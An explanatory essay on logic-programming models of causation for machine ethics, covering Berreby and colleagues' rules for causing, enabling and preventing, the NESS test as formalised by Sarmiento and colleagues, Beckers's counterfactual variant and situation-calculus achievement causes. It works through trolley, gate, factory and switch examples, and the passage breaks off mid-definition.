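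Courts are more selective than the 2018 rules, under which any later choice breaks the causal chain. According to the encyclopedia, a later actor breaks the chain in Anglo-American law only by acting without coercion and with great culpability, usually intentionally. The first person must not have supplied the motive, and the later actor must be a responsible agent, which rules out very young children. Under the 2018 rules, if John hands a loaded gun to a five-year-old who then fires it, he only enables the shot.

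The legal philosopher John Gardner argues in *Complicity and Causality* (2007) that accomplices make a causal difference through the people they help. If someone pays a hitman to kill an enemy, the payer causes the death, but only the hitman is the killer. Killing, roughly, is causing a death other than by contributing to a killing by someone else. Gardner thinks that calling the payer a killer too would erase the hitman's part as a responsible agent.

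Berreby and colleagues offer one extra rule for programmers who side with Gardner. Slightly shortened, it reads:

```
r(causes, E, T1, U) <- r(enables, E, T1, I), r(causes, I, T2, U), T1 < T2.
```

The expression `r(causes, E, T1, U)` means that event E, which occurred at time T1, causes U. Under one rule, if E enables a choice I, and I later causes an automatic event U, then E also causes U. With this rule in the program, John causes the harm to Sam.

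The extra rule goes further than Gardner (2008) does, because it turns every act of enabling into an act of causing and so removes a distinction he wanted to keep. In *Moore on Complicity and Causality*, Gardner calls his position "causal pluralism". He accepts that whoever contributes causally to a contribution also contributes to the final result, but he denies that causing someone to cause a result always amounts to causing it. He holds that a person can also contribute causally by facilitating or occasioning a result, as an accomplice may do.

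The 2018 paper also places Michael Moore, the legal philosopher whom Gardner was answering, on the side of Hart and Honoré, which is doubtful. Moore's *Causing, aiding, and the superfluity of accomplice liability* lists bad reasons for treating accomplices as non-causal or as a special case, including the claim that the other person's action is an intervening cause. His own classification of accomplices begins with those who are "truly causal". Gardner reports that Moore also holds that if x causes y and y causes z, then x causes z, and Gardner's reply denies this principle. The extra rule is therefore closer to Moore's view than to Gardner's, at least where the accomplice's help caused the other person's act.

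The rule also applies to its own conclusions, so it can trace causes back through any number of choices. If a gunsmith's work enables a dealer's sale, and the sale enables a fatal shooting, then both the sale and the gunsmith's work cause the death. The record still shows who enabled whom, so a moral rule could treat the gunsmith more leniently than the gunman.

With or without this rule, the program records help only if it supplies a precondition. If Pat already knows where Sam is and John only urges him on, it records no contribution from John. Gardner counts encouragement as a causal contribution if it actually encourages the wrongdoer, even if the wrongdoer would have gone ahead anyway. To represent this, the programmer would have to make "Pat feels encouraged" a precondition of the attack, which would wrongly imply that Pat could not have attacked without encouragement.

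### Preventing something

It is harder to trace prevention, because the program has to connect an action to an event that never occurred. Berreby and colleagues could have run the story a second time without the action and compared the results, but that would have meant processing the answer sets after the solver had finished. They instead define prevention within a single story. In both versions of the model, an event E prevents an automatic event U if three conditions are true:

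1. E ends a fluent that U needs, either directly or through a chain of further events.
2. All the other preconditions of U hold.
3. U does not occur.

Under the second condition, an agent gets no credit for stopping something that was not going to happen anyway. For example, a driver who brakes on an empty road has not prevented a collision. The third condition rules out credit for failed attempts, in which the event still happens by another route.

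The chain in the first condition is *hypothetical*, consisting of general facts about what leads to what, whether or not those events occur in the story. In *switch*, the agent's action ends the fluent "the train is on main section 0". According to the programmer's facts, a train on that section continues through sections 1, 2 and 3 to section 4, and a train on section 4 is a precondition for hitting the workmen. Throwing the switch therefore removes a precondition of the crash four sections ahead. The workmen are still on section 4 and the crash does not occur, so throwing the switch prevents it.

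The diverted train doesn't reach main section 2 either, where it could have hit the onlooker if he had been on the track. But he was on the bridge the whole time, so by the second condition the switch did not prevent a collision with him.

In *push*, the agent's action doesn't end any fluent. It leads to the collision with the onlooker, which stops the train and so prevents the collision with the five workmen. Their rescue therefore depends on the collision that kills the onlooker, whereas in *switch* it does not depend on the death of the man on the side track. Applying the doctrine of double effect requires this causal distinction, which the program derives from the same description of trains and tracks in both cases.

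The 2018 paper's text and program differ on whether the agent's push prevents the crash with the workmen. According to the text, it does, because an event that causes a preventing event also prevents the outcome. But the program's chain rule, as printed, covers only *causes* and *enables*, so the program counts the collision with the onlooker as preventing the crash, but not the push that caused it.

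Another difference is that hypothetical chains can pass through someone's choice in the 2015 version, but only through automatic events in the 2018 version. Suppose a friend of Sam's destroys the only note of Sam's address before Pat can read it, so Pat can no longer attack. Under the 2015 rules, the friend prevented the harm, even if Pat never meant to hurt anyone. Under the 2018 rules, the friend excludes Pat's attack, but the record contains no claim about the harm because it would have depended on Pat's decision.

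An event that excludes an action removes the choice of whether to perform it, so it also excludes the corresponding omission. If someone locks a lifeguard in a hut, the lifeguard cannot rescue a drowning swimmer and cannot be guilty of deciding not to.

However, the person who locked the door ought to answer for the drowning. Lawyers call such cases *double prevention*, because the wrongdoer prevents someone else from preventing a harm. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that the law often treats the wrongdoer as a cause of the harm. The 2018 rules do not, because each of the four relations starts from an event that occurred, and the rescue did not. The record shows that locking the door excluded the rescue, but does not link the locking to the death. A programmer could add that link by hand, by making "no lifeguard is free" a precondition of drowning, but the model was supposed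 to make this unnecessary.

### Omissions as events

A bystander who watches a child drown performs no action, so no causal chain can start. The 2018 model solves this by treating an omission as an event that occurs when an agent could have performed an action and didn't. Each omission corresponds to one particular action, so a bystander who neither jumps in nor calls for help commits two omissions.

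An omission has the opposite effects of the omitted action. If turning off a light makes "the light is on" false, then omitting to turn it off has "the light is on" as an effect. Berreby and colleagues describe these effects as purely causal, since an omission leaves the world as it was. With these effects, the program can build a causal chain in which not pulling the child out causes "the child is in the water", which causes the drowning.

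Gardner and Moore also disagree about whether omissions can be causes. Gardner holds that any adequate account of causation must show how people contribute to results by failing to act. Moore leaves omissions out of his account, although he accepts that someone who fails to prevent a wrong can be an accomplice to it.

Gardner imagines a parent who goes away for a month and leaves a toddler locked in the house without food. The parent has killed the child. If the parent instead fails to stop someone else from poisoning the child, the parent is at most an accomplice. The four relations distinguish these cases in the same way, since not feeding the child causes the death, while not stopping the poisoner enables the poisoner's action. The extra rule for complicity would remove this distinction, because both parents would then cause the death.

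The usual objection to treating omissions as causes is that there would be far too many of them. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, England defeated the Spanish Armada partly because no Martian spaceships came to help the Spanish. The 2018 model excludes such cases because an omission requires an agent and an action that the programmer has listed. But on a crowded beach, each listed person who could have saved the child still counts as a cause of the drowning, once for every available method of rescue. Berreby and colleagues accept that "very many omissions occur" in such situations.

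In Anglo-American law, people are usually not liable for failing to prevent harm. They can be liable if they caused the danger, have undertaken to help, or have a special status, such as that of a parent. The causal rules don't make these distinctions, so a moral rule has to distinguish a lifeguard who fails to prevent a drowning from sunbathers who also fail to prevent it.

The model also has a rule meant to stop the same omission from recurring. An action does not count as possible at the time point immediately after someone omits it. This only halves the number of omissions, because the action becomes possible again one step later and the agent omits it again. Over ten time points, a bystander who does nothing omits the same rescue five times. The rule also has the unwanted effect that a bystander who hesitates for one time point cannot jump in at the next.

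A more serious problem appears when two people can perform the same kind of action. Suppose Ann and Ben can each close an open gate, and only Ben does. Ann's omission has "the gate is open" as an effect, which the printed rules treat like the effect of any other event. Making a fluent true takes precedence, as with the lamp that two people operate at once, so the gate stays open although Ben has closed it. The paper's text rules this out, since omissions are not supposed to change the world. But the program uses `effect` for both causal and physical effects, and it would need a separate predicate for each to match the text.

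### A gate that opens twice

A simple example shows how well the chain rule works. A driverless car is rolling towards a gate and will pass through automatically if the gate is open when the car arrives. Ann and Cara can each open the gate when it is closed, and Ben can close it when it is open. The first column below uses the 2018 time numbering, which starts at 1.

| Time | What happens | Relation to the car's passing, under the 2018 rules |
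|---|---|---|
| 1 | Ann opens the gate | Causes it |
| 2 | Ben closes the gate | None, but enables Cara's action |
| 3 | Cara opens the gate | Causes it |
| 4 | Ben leaves the gate open | Causes it |
| 5 | The car arrives and passes through | |

Cara clearly belongs in the list of causes, and there is a case for including Ben's omission at time 4. Ann does not belong there, because Ben had already undone what she did. She appears because of how the program joins links. Her action causes the fluent "the gate is open", and that fluent causes the car to pass. The chain rule checks that the second link comes later than the first (5 is greater than 1), but not that the gate stayed open in between. The program uses the same fluent for Ann's opening of the gate and Cara's.

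The 2015 rules do worse because `consequence` doesn't include times. If Ben closes the gate after the car has gone and Ann opens it again that evening, then under these rules her evening action also causes the car to have passed. The program records when each event happened, but the rule discards the times before it joins the causal links.

The extra rule for complicity gives an even stranger result, that Ben's closing the gate caused the car to get through it. Cara could open the gate only because it was closed, so Ben's closing it at time 2 enabled her action, which caused the car to pass.

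These mistakes would matter in a real investigation. If the car later injures someone, Ann's role appears the same as Cara's in the record, even though the gate was shut again before the car came near it. Sarmiento and colleagues later fixed the problem with a definition of cause based on the NESS test.

Both versions have a related weakness. When they attribute an effect to an event, they check that the fluent holds afterwards, but not that it was false before. If Cara presses the "open" button while the gate is already open, her press counts as a cause of the gate being open. Berreby and colleagues acknowledge that their rules assume well-defined actions, which never make a fluent true when it already is. The programmer can ensure this by making "the gate is closed" a precondition for opening it, as in the story above.

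### Two rescuers

A similar test of the prevention rules has two people each remove a different precondition of the same harm. On the same trolley track, with the workmen on main section 4, Ann can divert the train and Ben can get the workmen off the track. Either act is enough to save them. The test avoids the problems with omissions by assuming that the program contains only actions and automatic events, and that throwing the switch has priority over the train's running on.

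| What happens | Who prevents the crash, 2015 rules | Who prevents the crash, 2018 rules |
|---|---|---|
| Only Ann acts | Ann | Ann |
| Only Ben acts | Nobody | Ben |
| Ann acts, then Ben | Nobody | Ann |
| Ben acts, then Ann | Nobody | Nobody |
| Both act at once | Nobody | Nobody |

The 2015 program has one agent who acts once, so the stories with two people go beyond its scope. But it also fails when Ben acts alone at the start, because it wrongly implements the condition that all the other preconditions hold. It withholds credit if any of them is missing at any time in the story, even before the act. A crash on section 4 requires the train to be there, and at the start the train is still on section 0. Ben therefore gets no credit for clearing the track, although the train later runs through the place where the men were standing. Ann's case avoids this problem only because the other precondition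 is the workmen's position, and they are on section 4 from the beginning.

The 2018 rules no longer require the other preconditions to hold throughout, only that they all hold at the same moment at least once after the act. When Ben acts alone, the train reaches section 4 at time 5, so he prevents the crash.

Suppose Ann diverts the train and Ben clears the track two steps later. The workmen are still on section 4 immediately after Ann acts, so she qualifies. Ben does not qualify, because the train never reaches section 4. This is reasonable, since the men were no longer in danger when Ben reached them.

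By the same reasoning, Ben should get the credit if he clears the track first and Ann then diverts the train at a switch further along the line, because the train can't hit the men once they are off the track. But the rule requires a later moment at which the train is on section 4, and Ann's action prevents that, so Ben gets no credit. Ann gets none either, because nobody is on the track after her action. The rule therefore credits the earlier rescuer only if the other preconditions of the harm hold for at least a moment after the rescue. The men are on the track from the start, while the train arrives later, and under the rule this accident of timing decides whether anyone saved them.

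If both act at time 1, each removes the precondition that the other needs, so again neither counts as preventing the crash. This is the firing squad case in reverse, since either act alone would have saved the men. The resemblance comes from the condition about the other preconditions, which Berreby and colleagues included to guarantee that the harm would have happened without the act. That is not true of either act here, because the other would still have prevented the harm. The 2018 paper also has separate tests that compare a story with versions in which people choose differently, but those tests start from the relations already in the record, which contains none between either rescuer and the crash.

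## The NESS test: finding causes when several would have been enough

The but-for test fails in the firing squad case because it depends on what would have happened if one rifleman had held his fire. Wright (1985), in *Causation in Tort Law*, proposed a test that starts from what actually happened. A condition is a cause if it belongs to a set of conditions that were all present and together enough to produce the outcome, and the rest of the set would not have been enough without it. NESS stands for "necessary element of a sufficient set".

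One rifleman's shot, his good aim and the prisoner standing in front of him formed a set of conditions that was sufficient for the death. Without the shot, the rest of the set would not have been sufficient, so the shot was a cause. The other rifleman's shot was also a cause, as part of its own set. The but-for test requires a cause to be necessary for the outcome, but Wright's test requires only what he calls weak necessity, meaning that the cause is necessary for one set to be sufficient.

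When Suzy's rock arrives before Billy's, his throw is not a necessary part of any set of actual conditions sufficient to break the bottle, because such a set would have to include the bottle being intact when his rock arrives.

Sarmiento and colleagues trace the idea behind the NESS test to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that one thing causes another if things like the second always follow things like the first. John Stuart Mill added in 1843 that several different sets of conditions can each be enough for the same effect, but he considered the cause to be the whole set. The philosopher J. L. Mackie counted each element of the set as a cause. *The Utility of the NESS Test of Factual Causation in Scots Law* describes an earlier legal test by Hart and Honoré as largely identical to Wright's. Fumerton and Kress (2001) report in *Causation and the Law* that most scholars consider Wright's analysis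 an improvement on Hart and Honoré's. Wright (2023) reports in *Dialogues on Causation with Stapleton* that courts increasingly use his analysis, including the highest courts of Australia, the United Kingdom and the United States.

Halpern (2008), in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures*, objects that the NESS test does not define "sufficient". Logical sufficiency is not enough. If the taps in a village are dry and only a fault at the water plant could dry them up, it follows that the plant has failed, but the dry taps did not cause the failure. Wright (2011), in *The NESS Account of Natural Causation*, therefore requires *causal* sufficiency, which means that the conditions must be exactly those in the "if" part of a causal law. Such a law runs in one direction only, here from the fault to the taps. The test thus takes causal laws for granted and cannot discover them. In a program,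 the programmer supplies them by stating what triggers each event and what its effects are.

### Working back from the outcome

The definition by Sarmiento and colleagues applies the test to the trace of a story. Bourgne (2023), in *Éthique et causalité*, a set of lecture slides, presents the method as a series of steps, which come down to these:

1. Find a set of literals (fluents or their negations) that are true at the time of the outcome and together guarantee it. The set must be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would do. Sarmiento and colleagues call it a *backing*.
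2. For each literal in the backing, go back to the moment when it last became true. By definition, it has stayed true from then until the outcome.
3. For each of those moments, find a minimal set of events whose effects made the literals true.

The events found in the third step are *direct NESS-causes* of the outcome. The backing is Wright's sufficient set, the minimality requirement ensures necessity, and the method considers only events that occurred.

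Three propositions in the paper turn this into rules that one can apply by hand. The first covers a single literal `l` that is true at time `u`:

```
event e at time t is a direct NESS-cause of l at u  if and only if
    l is false at t,
    e makes l true when it occurs in the state at t, and
    l is true at every time after t, up to and including u.
```

The second rule covers conditions joined by "and". An event is a direct NESS-cause of the whole if it is a direct NESS-cause of at least one part. The third rule covers alternatives joined by "or", such as "A and B, or C", and applies the second rule to each alternative that is true at the time in question.

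The first rule removes two of the mistakes that the 2018 rules made about the gate and the driverless car. Ann opened the gate, Ben closed it, and Cara opened it again before the car arrived. Ann's action no longer counts as a cause, because the gate did not stay open after it. If Cara presses the "open" button while the gate is open, her press doesn't count either, because "the gate is open" was already true.

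Direct causes are often uninformative. The direct cause of the dry taps is a fault at the water plant, and anyone assessing an agent's conduct will want to know what led to the fault. Sarmiento and colleagues add two further relations for this. An event is an *actual cause* of a second event if it is a NESS-cause of the second event's triggering conditions. A *NESS-cause* of an outcome is either a direct NESS-cause or an actual cause of another NESS-cause. Slightly simplified, the program's rules are:

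```
ness(E1, F)    <- direct_ness(E1, F).
ness(E1, F)    <- actual(E1, E2), ness(E2, F).
actual(E1, E2) <- ness(E1, C), trigger(C, E2), automatic(E2).
```

E1 and E2 are events and F and C are conditions, each with its time. The program keeps tracing each automatic event back to whatever triggered it until it reaches an action, which someone chose to perform, or a placeholder event before time 0, since the model contains nothing earlier. Because the program stops at actions, Ben's closing of the gate is not a cause of the car's passing, even though Cara could not have opened the gate if he had not closed it.

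### Two factories and a lake

In the pollution story, either factory's waste is enough to leave the village without water, given that the treatment plant for the medicine waste is out of order. The but-for test finds no cause, because the village would have lost its water even with only one of the factories. The table shows how the NESS rules work back from the dry taps at time 3.

| Step | Both factories start at time 0 | Speakers at time 0, medicines at time 1 |
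|---|---|---|
| What made "village without water" true? | The water plant fault at time 2 | The water plant fault at time 2 |
| What triggered the fault? | "Lake over the threshold", true since the discharge at time 1 | "Lake over the threshold", true since the discharge at time 1 |
| What triggered the discharge? | Speaker waste; also medicine waste with the treatment plant out of order | Speaker waste |
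| Which events made those conditions true? | Making speakers; making medicines; the placeholder for the breakdown | Making speakers |

If both factories start at the same time, both alternatives in the discharge's triggering condition are true at time 1, so both factories are causes under the third rule. Whatever put the treatment plant out of order is also a cause.

Sarmiento and colleagues list these three events as a single sufficient set. Their definition yields two sets, because a backing may not contain anything superfluous. One set contains only the making of speakers, and the other contains the making of medicines and the breakdown. The causes are the same, but the separate sets are more informative for an ethical assessment because they show that the speaker factory polluted the lake without anything else going wrong, whereas the medicine factory did so only because its treatment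 plant failed. They also define a set of causes as *decisional* if it consists entirely of actions, and describe the pooled set as the closest this story comes to one. However, the speaker factory's set is already decisional, because the only event in it is an action.

If the medicine factory starts one step later, making medicines is an actual cause only of a later discharge. That discharge has no actual effects, so no causal chain leads from it to the village. Only the speaker factory is a cause of the harm, which matches the usual judgment about preemption.

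In a version from Bourgne's slides, three factories each pour 60 litres of waste into a river that becomes toxic above 100 litres, so no single factory pours enough to make it toxic. The programmer can write the triggering condition as "waste from 1 and 2, or from 1 and 3, or from 2 and 3". If all three pour at once, all three alternatives are true and each factory is a cause, even though any two would have been enough. If the third pours after the other two, the river is already toxic and only the first two are causes.

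These answers are sensible, but fluents in this language are only true or false, so the programmer has to write out every combination of polluters that would be enough. With ten factories, any five of which are enough, there would be 252 combinations.

### Three switches

The paper's other main example is based on Stanley Milgram's experiments on obedience. A person is strapped to electrodes in a circuit with a power source and three switches in parallel. Current flows if the source is on and at least one switch is closed. Four other people each control one component.

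| Time | Switch 1 | Switch 2 | Switch 3 | Source | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Closed | Open | Open | Off | Open switch 1; close switch 2 |
| 1 | Open | Closed | Open | Off | Close switch 3; turn on the source |
| 2 | Open | Closed | Closed | On | |

At time 2 the current has two backings, "switch 2 closed and source on" and "switch 3 closed and source on". The direct NESS-causes are therefore closing switch 2, closing switch 3 and turning on the source.

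Sarmiento and colleagues compare this with the answer they think Batusov and Soutchanski's 2018 definition would give. That definition looks for *achievement causes*, which *On the Semantics of Primary Cause in Hybrid Dynamic Domains* (2026) explains as causes of an effect that was false before the actions in the scenario and true afterwards. As Sarmiento and colleagues read it, the achievement causes would be turning on the source and whatever closed switch 1 before the scenario began. Closing switch 2 would only be a "maintenance cause", which protects something already achieved. They leave switch 3 out of the comparison because the earlier definition does not cover simultaneous actions.

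Switch 1 was open when the current began to flow, so its earlier position seems to have contributed nothing. The odd answer makes sense if one traces the condition "at least one switch is closed" as a whole, because that condition has been true continuously since before time 0 and switch 1 first made it true. To avoid this answer, Sarmiento and colleagues trace each switch separately. Their program carries a cause forward in time for a single literal, but not for a compound condition.

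They also considered dropping switch 3 from the list because switch 2 closed first, but kept it because they thought dropping it would confuse causation with responsibility. A court might excuse the person at switch 3 for coming second, but in Wright's scheme that question belongs to the later inquiry into proximate cause.

Suppose instead that the third switch closes at time 2, when the current is already flowing. Closing it does not cause the shock that starts at time 2. By the third rule, though, it is a direct NESS-cause of the current flowing at time 3, because "switch 3 closed and source on" is then a true alternative. Closing the switch is therefore a cause of the harm from time 3 onwards if the programmer defines the harm as the current flowing, but not if the programmer treats electrocution as an event that harms the victim once.

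### What the theorems guarantee

The paper states three theorems, one each for direct NESS-causes, NESS-causes and actual causes. According to each, the program derives the relation if and only if the definition implies it. The program is therefore sound (it never reports a cause that the definition excludes) and complete (it never misses a cause that the definition implies). The theorems cover only the translation from definition to program, so they don't show that the definition captures what people mean by "cause" or that a given model describes its story correctly.

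They apply only when time runs in whole steps, nothing happens by chance, and the conditions are in minimal disjunctive form. A condition in this form is a list of alternatives joined by "or", each of them a list of literals joined by "and", where no alternative implies another. This excludes a condition such as "the alarm rings if there is smoke, or if there is smoke and heat", because the second alternative is redundant. The definition ignores that alternative because its backing is not minimal, but the program would use it and report a heater as a cause of the alarm.

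Even within these limits, the published theorems do not always hold. Suppose a device starts when a lamp and a heater are both on. Ann turns on the lamp, and at the same moment Ben throws a master switch that turns on both. Under the definition, Ann's action is not a cause, because the minimal set of events that makes both literals true contains only Ben's action. Under the second rule, which the program follows, Ann's action is a cause because she turned on the lamp and the lamp is part of the condition. The program therefore reports her action as a cause, which contradicts the theorem on direct NESS-causes. The program's answer is arguably better, since Ann's action was enough for the lamp to be on and the lamp was needed for the device to start.

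The third theorem has a simpler flaw. It covers every kind of event, including actions, while the program searches for actual causes of automatic events only. The paper's discussion makes clear that the chain should stop at an action, but the formal definitions omit this. Both flaws look easy to repair, and neither affects the factory or switch examples.

### Prevention, omissions and help

The definition works well for things that happened but poorly for things that did not. In *switch*, the five workmen are alive at the end, but "the workmen are alive" has been true since the start, so by the first rule its only direct cause is the placeholder event at time −1. The program can therefore establish that throwing the switch killed one person, but not that it saved the five workmen.

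Sarmiento and colleagues acknowledge the gap and leave the relation "prevent" to future work. They sketch an approach in which an event fails to occur because something made a blocking condition true, and the causes of that condition are the causes of the non-occurrence. This would work for Ben, one of the two rescuers on the trolley track, who blocks the crash by clearing the workmen from section 4, making "the workmen are not on section 4" true. It would not work for Ann, who diverts the train before it reaches that section. The condition that blocks the crash in her case, "the train is not on section 4", has been true all along, so she would get no credit. To credit her, the program would need information about where the train was heading, which the hypothetical chains of Berreby and colleagues were meant to provide.

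Triggering conditions that contain an "or" add another difficulty. Repairing the treatment plant stops the medicine factory from polluting the lake, but the speaker factory still can. To prevent a discharge, an agent would have to block every alternative, or block the last one after other agents had blocked the rest.

In July 2023 Bourgne's list of future work still included prevention, along with omissions, the relations "enables" and "excludes", and agents' knowledge and intentions. Others have defined prevention in different frameworks. *A Semantics for Causing, Enabling, and Preventing Verbs Using Structural Causal Models*, by Cao, Geiger and colleagues, gives formal meanings for nine English verbs. *Causing is Achieving* (2023) distinguishes preconditions that must be true for something to occur from "preventive" ones that must be false. In its account, one thing allows another if it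 achieves a precondition that must be true or prevents one that must be false. To define prevention in the language of Sarmiento and colleagues, a programmer would still have to adapt one of these accounts to simultaneous events and to conditions with alternatives.

Adding omissions as events, as the 2018 model does, would not be enough. When a bystander fails to pull a child out of the water, "the child is in the water" is already true. The omission therefore has no actual effects, so under the first rule it can never be a cause.

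Enabling looks easier to define. Sarmiento and colleagues suggest replacing the triggering conditions in the definition of actual cause with preconditions. Someone who leaves a door open would then enable a burglary without causing it, as in the 2018 model.

### Rival versions of the test

The best-developed alternative uses a *structural equation model*, in which an equation computes each variable's value from the values of others. Most definitions of causation in this framework, including the influential one by Halpern and Pearl, require some form of but-for dependence with other facts held fixed. Wright has been sceptical of them. Beckers (2020), in *The Counterfactual NESS Definition of Causation*, replies that the equations can serve just as well as Wright's causal laws.

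In his version, a set of values is sufficient for an outcome if the outcome's equation yields it whatever values the remaining variables take. One value is a direct NESS-cause of the outcome if it belongs to an actual sufficient set that would not be sufficient without it, and a NESS-cause if a chain of direct NESS-causes connects it to the outcome. Applied to Suzy and Billy, the equations are:

```
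suzy_hits  = suzy_throws
billy_hits = billy_throws and not suzy_hits
shatters   = suzy_hits or billy_hits
```

If Suzy and Billy both throw, only Suzy's throw is a cause, which is the right result. But if Suzy stands still and Billy throws, her standing still causes her rock not to hit, which partly enables Billy's rock to hit and shatter the bottle. By this chain, Suzy caused the bottle to break by *not* throwing. Beckers calls this result unacceptable. Sarmiento and colleagues avoid it, but only because omissions cannot be causes in their language.

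The problem also arises with ordinary actions, and in those cases their definition has it too. Suppose Cara is replaced by a motor that opens the gate whenever the gate is closed and a car approaches. Ben closes the gate, the motor opens it, and the car passes. Because the motor acts automatically, the causal chain no longer stops at the opening of the gate, and Ben's closing the gate becomes a cause of the car getting through.

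*Integrating Temporality and Causality into Acyclic Argumentation Frameworks using a Transition System* (Munro, Sarmiento and colleagues, 2023) applies the definitions to debate and contains the same pattern. It treats stating an argument as an action, and changes in which arguments are acceptable as automatic events. In its example, a doctor asks for a baby to have an MRI scan today, the radiologist objects that today's schedule is full, and the doctor answers that it is an emergency. The answer defeats the objection and makes the request acceptable again. Under the definitions, the radiologist's objection is one of the causes of the final acceptance, because an argument can become acceptable again only after something has made it unacceptable.

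Beckers's remedy, *counterfactual NESS* (CNESS), adds a condition on the path a causal chain takes through the variables. An act is a cause only if some alternative to it would not have been a NESS-cause of the same outcome along the same path or part of it. When Suzy stands still, her act does not meet this condition. Its path to the broken bottle runs through both `suzy_hits` and `billy_hits`, and if she had thrown, the bottle would have broken through `suzy_hits` alone, which is part of that path. When both children throw, her throw meets the condition, because if she had stood still, the path to the broken bottle would have included `billy_hits`, which is not on the path from her throw.

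For Ben and the motor, the simplest equations are:

```
motor_opens = ben_closes
gate_open   = motor_opens or not ben_closes
```

CNESS correctly rules out Ben's closing the gate as a cause here. If he had left the gate alone, it would have been open without any intermediate step, and a path with no steps counts as part of every path. But if the modeller adds a variable for the gate staying open, `stays_open = not ben_closes`, and makes `gate_open` true if `motor_opens` or `stays_open` is true, the alternative runs through a variable that is not on the original path. Ben's action then becomes a cause again, although the story has not changed.

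Alexander Bochman formalised the NESS test in 2018 in a logic called the causal calculus. Sarmiento and colleagues describe the attempt as successful, but Beckers calls it incorrect for two reasons. First, actual causation in Bochman's theory is not transitive, whereas Wright's test allows chains of any length. Second, in one of Bochman's own examples, an outcome would not have occurred without a certain condition, yet that condition is not a cause under the theory. Beckers is defending a rival definition, and the Ben and motor case suggests that giving up transitivity is not obviously a fault. His second reason is stronger, because even people who think a cause need not pass the but-for test normally accept that passing it is enough.

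The NESS test may not have a single correct formal definition. *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (Beckers, 2021) distinguishes six meanings of "sufficient" and two of "necessary", which combine into twelve definitions. One of these is equivalent to the latest version of the Halpern–Pearl definition, which is usually seen as a competitor to the NESS test.

Michael Moore's objection is more basic. Wright (2024) says in *Moore on Causation and Responsibility* that Moore rejects all "generalist" accounts of causation, including NESS. Wright answers that Moore relies too much on intuition, specifically his own.

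### How factual is the inquiry?

Wright and Puppe (2024), in *Causation*, describe the NESS test as factual, and Sarmiento and colleagues chose it for that reason. The rules meet this standard because they contain no moral terms and refer only to events that occurred and conditions that held. But somebody has to write the model to which the rules are applied. In *Broken Brakes and Dreaming Drivers* (2024; abstract on PhilArchive), Enno Fischer notes that model-based definitions of causation are viable in law only if someone can provide suitable models of legal cases.

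Some of what a modeller writes states a fact. In Bourgne's program for Suzy and Billy, both children throw at time 0, and a priority rule puts Suzy's hit ahead of Billy's. Without that rule, both rocks would hit at time 1 and both throws would be causes, but a witness or a camera could confirm whose rock arrived first.

The length of a time step can change which events count as causes. In the original story, the medicine factory starts production a few hours after the speaker factory. If each step is an hour, the speaker factory alone causes the harm. If each step is a day, both factories start in the same step and both are causes. With steps of a minute, two factories that opened at the same time could get different verdicts because one had a shorter pipe to the lake, so shorter steps are not necessarily more accurate. No fact about the world makes one length correct, yet the choice could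 affect who has to pay, because the law treats simultaneous causes and preemption differently.

The wording of a condition can matter too. The paper's discharge occurs if there is speaker waste, or if there is medicine waste and the treatment plant is out of order. A careful programmer might prefer to list the cases one by one:

- speaker waste, and the treatment plant is out of order
- speaker waste, and the treatment plant is working
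- medicine waste, and the treatment plant is out of order

The two versions are logically equivalent, and both are in the minimal form that the theorems require. Suppose only the speaker factory is running and the treatment plant is broken. Under the paper's wording, the speaker factory is the only cause of the pollution. Under the list, the first case holds, so the breakdown is also a cause, although speaker waste never goes through that plant. An investigator using the list might then look for the engineer who neglected the treatment plant.

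Beckers raises the same complaint against Baldwin and Neufeld's earlier formalisation of the NESS test, which can give different verdicts for equivalent forms of the same equation. His own definition avoids the problem because it depends only on the values an equation yields. Sarmiento and colleagues could avoid it by requiring programmers to remove every literal that makes no difference, so that the first two cases merge into "speaker waste".

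## Causal chains in the situation calculus

In 2018, Vitaliy Batusov and Mikhail Soutchanski proposed an account of causes in the situation calculus that avoids this dependence on wording, and Shakil Khan and Yves Lespérance reformulated it in 2021. The definition considers only when a condition as a whole became true, so equivalent wordings of the discharge condition always give the same causes. The account also differs from the Paris group's on a moral question, because it counts whatever made an action possible as a cause of that action's results.

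### Situations as histories

The event calculus has a linear time line that runs whether or not anything happens, but the situation calculus has no separate time line. It starts from an initial situation, `S0`, and `do(a, s)` is the situation that results when event `a` occurs in situation `s`. If a robot picks up a cup and then drops it, the resulting situation is `do(drop(cup), do(pickup(cup), S0))`. A situation is therefore a history of events, and two different histories are different situations even if they leave the world in the same state. Each event adds one to a situation's time-stamp, however long it takes.

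Histories can branch in the situation calculus. `do(switch, S0)` and `do(push, S0)` are two situations in the same theory, and a single formula can include both. The program by Berreby and colleagues instead builds a separate answer set for each choice.

In this literature, "action" means any event, including the rupture of a pipe. There is no special category for automatic events, so when a train rolls on by itself, the history must include an event for each stretch of track. The definition of cause therefore treats people's choices like any other event.

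A programmer describes the world mainly with two kinds of axiom. Liu and Belle (2025), in *A Counterfactual Cause in Situation Calculus*, use a small world in which a robot can pick up, drop, repair and rapidly cool objects. Cooling makes an object fragile. Two of the axioms, in simplified notation, are:

```
possible(drop(x), s)  <->  holding(x, s)
broken(x, do(a, s))   <->  (a = drop(x) and fragile(x, s))
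                           or (broken(x, s) and a != repair(x))
```

The double arrow means "if and only if". The first line is a *precondition axiom*, under which the robot can drop an object exactly when it is holding that object. The second is a *successor-state axiom*, which lists everything that can change one fluent. An object is broken after an event if the event was dropping it while it was fragile, or if it was already broken and the event was not a repair. Because the axiom covers every case, it also determines when the fluent stays the same, so the programmer needs no separate rule of inertia.

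The event calculus programs list the effects of each event, while a successor-state axiom lists the possible sources of each change. The axiom can also include circumstances such as fragility, which require a separate automatic event in the language of Sarmiento and colleagues. Since the situation calculus uses classical negation, the programmer can leave facts unspecified. If nobody specifies whether the cup is fragile, the theory implies neither that it will break nor that it will survive, whereas in the 2015 program the cup would be non-fragile by default.

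Successor-state axioms also let a program answer questions about later situations by working backwards, a technique called *regression*. To find out whether a cup will be broken after the robot drops it, the program replaces "broken after the drop" with the right-hand side of the axiom, so the question becomes whether the cup is fragile or already broken before the drop. Repeating this step turns a question about the situation after many actions into one about the initial situation.

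### The last event that made the difference

The definition applies to outcomes that were false at the start and true at the end, and the causes it finds are called *achievement causes*. It has two parts:

An event *a* directly causes *F* in history *s* if and only if *a* occurs in *s*, *F* is false just before *a*, and *F* is true from just after *a* until the end of *s*.

event b also causes F in history s  if
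    a directly causes F in s, and
    b causes "a is possible, and F would be true after a"
        in the part of s before a.
```

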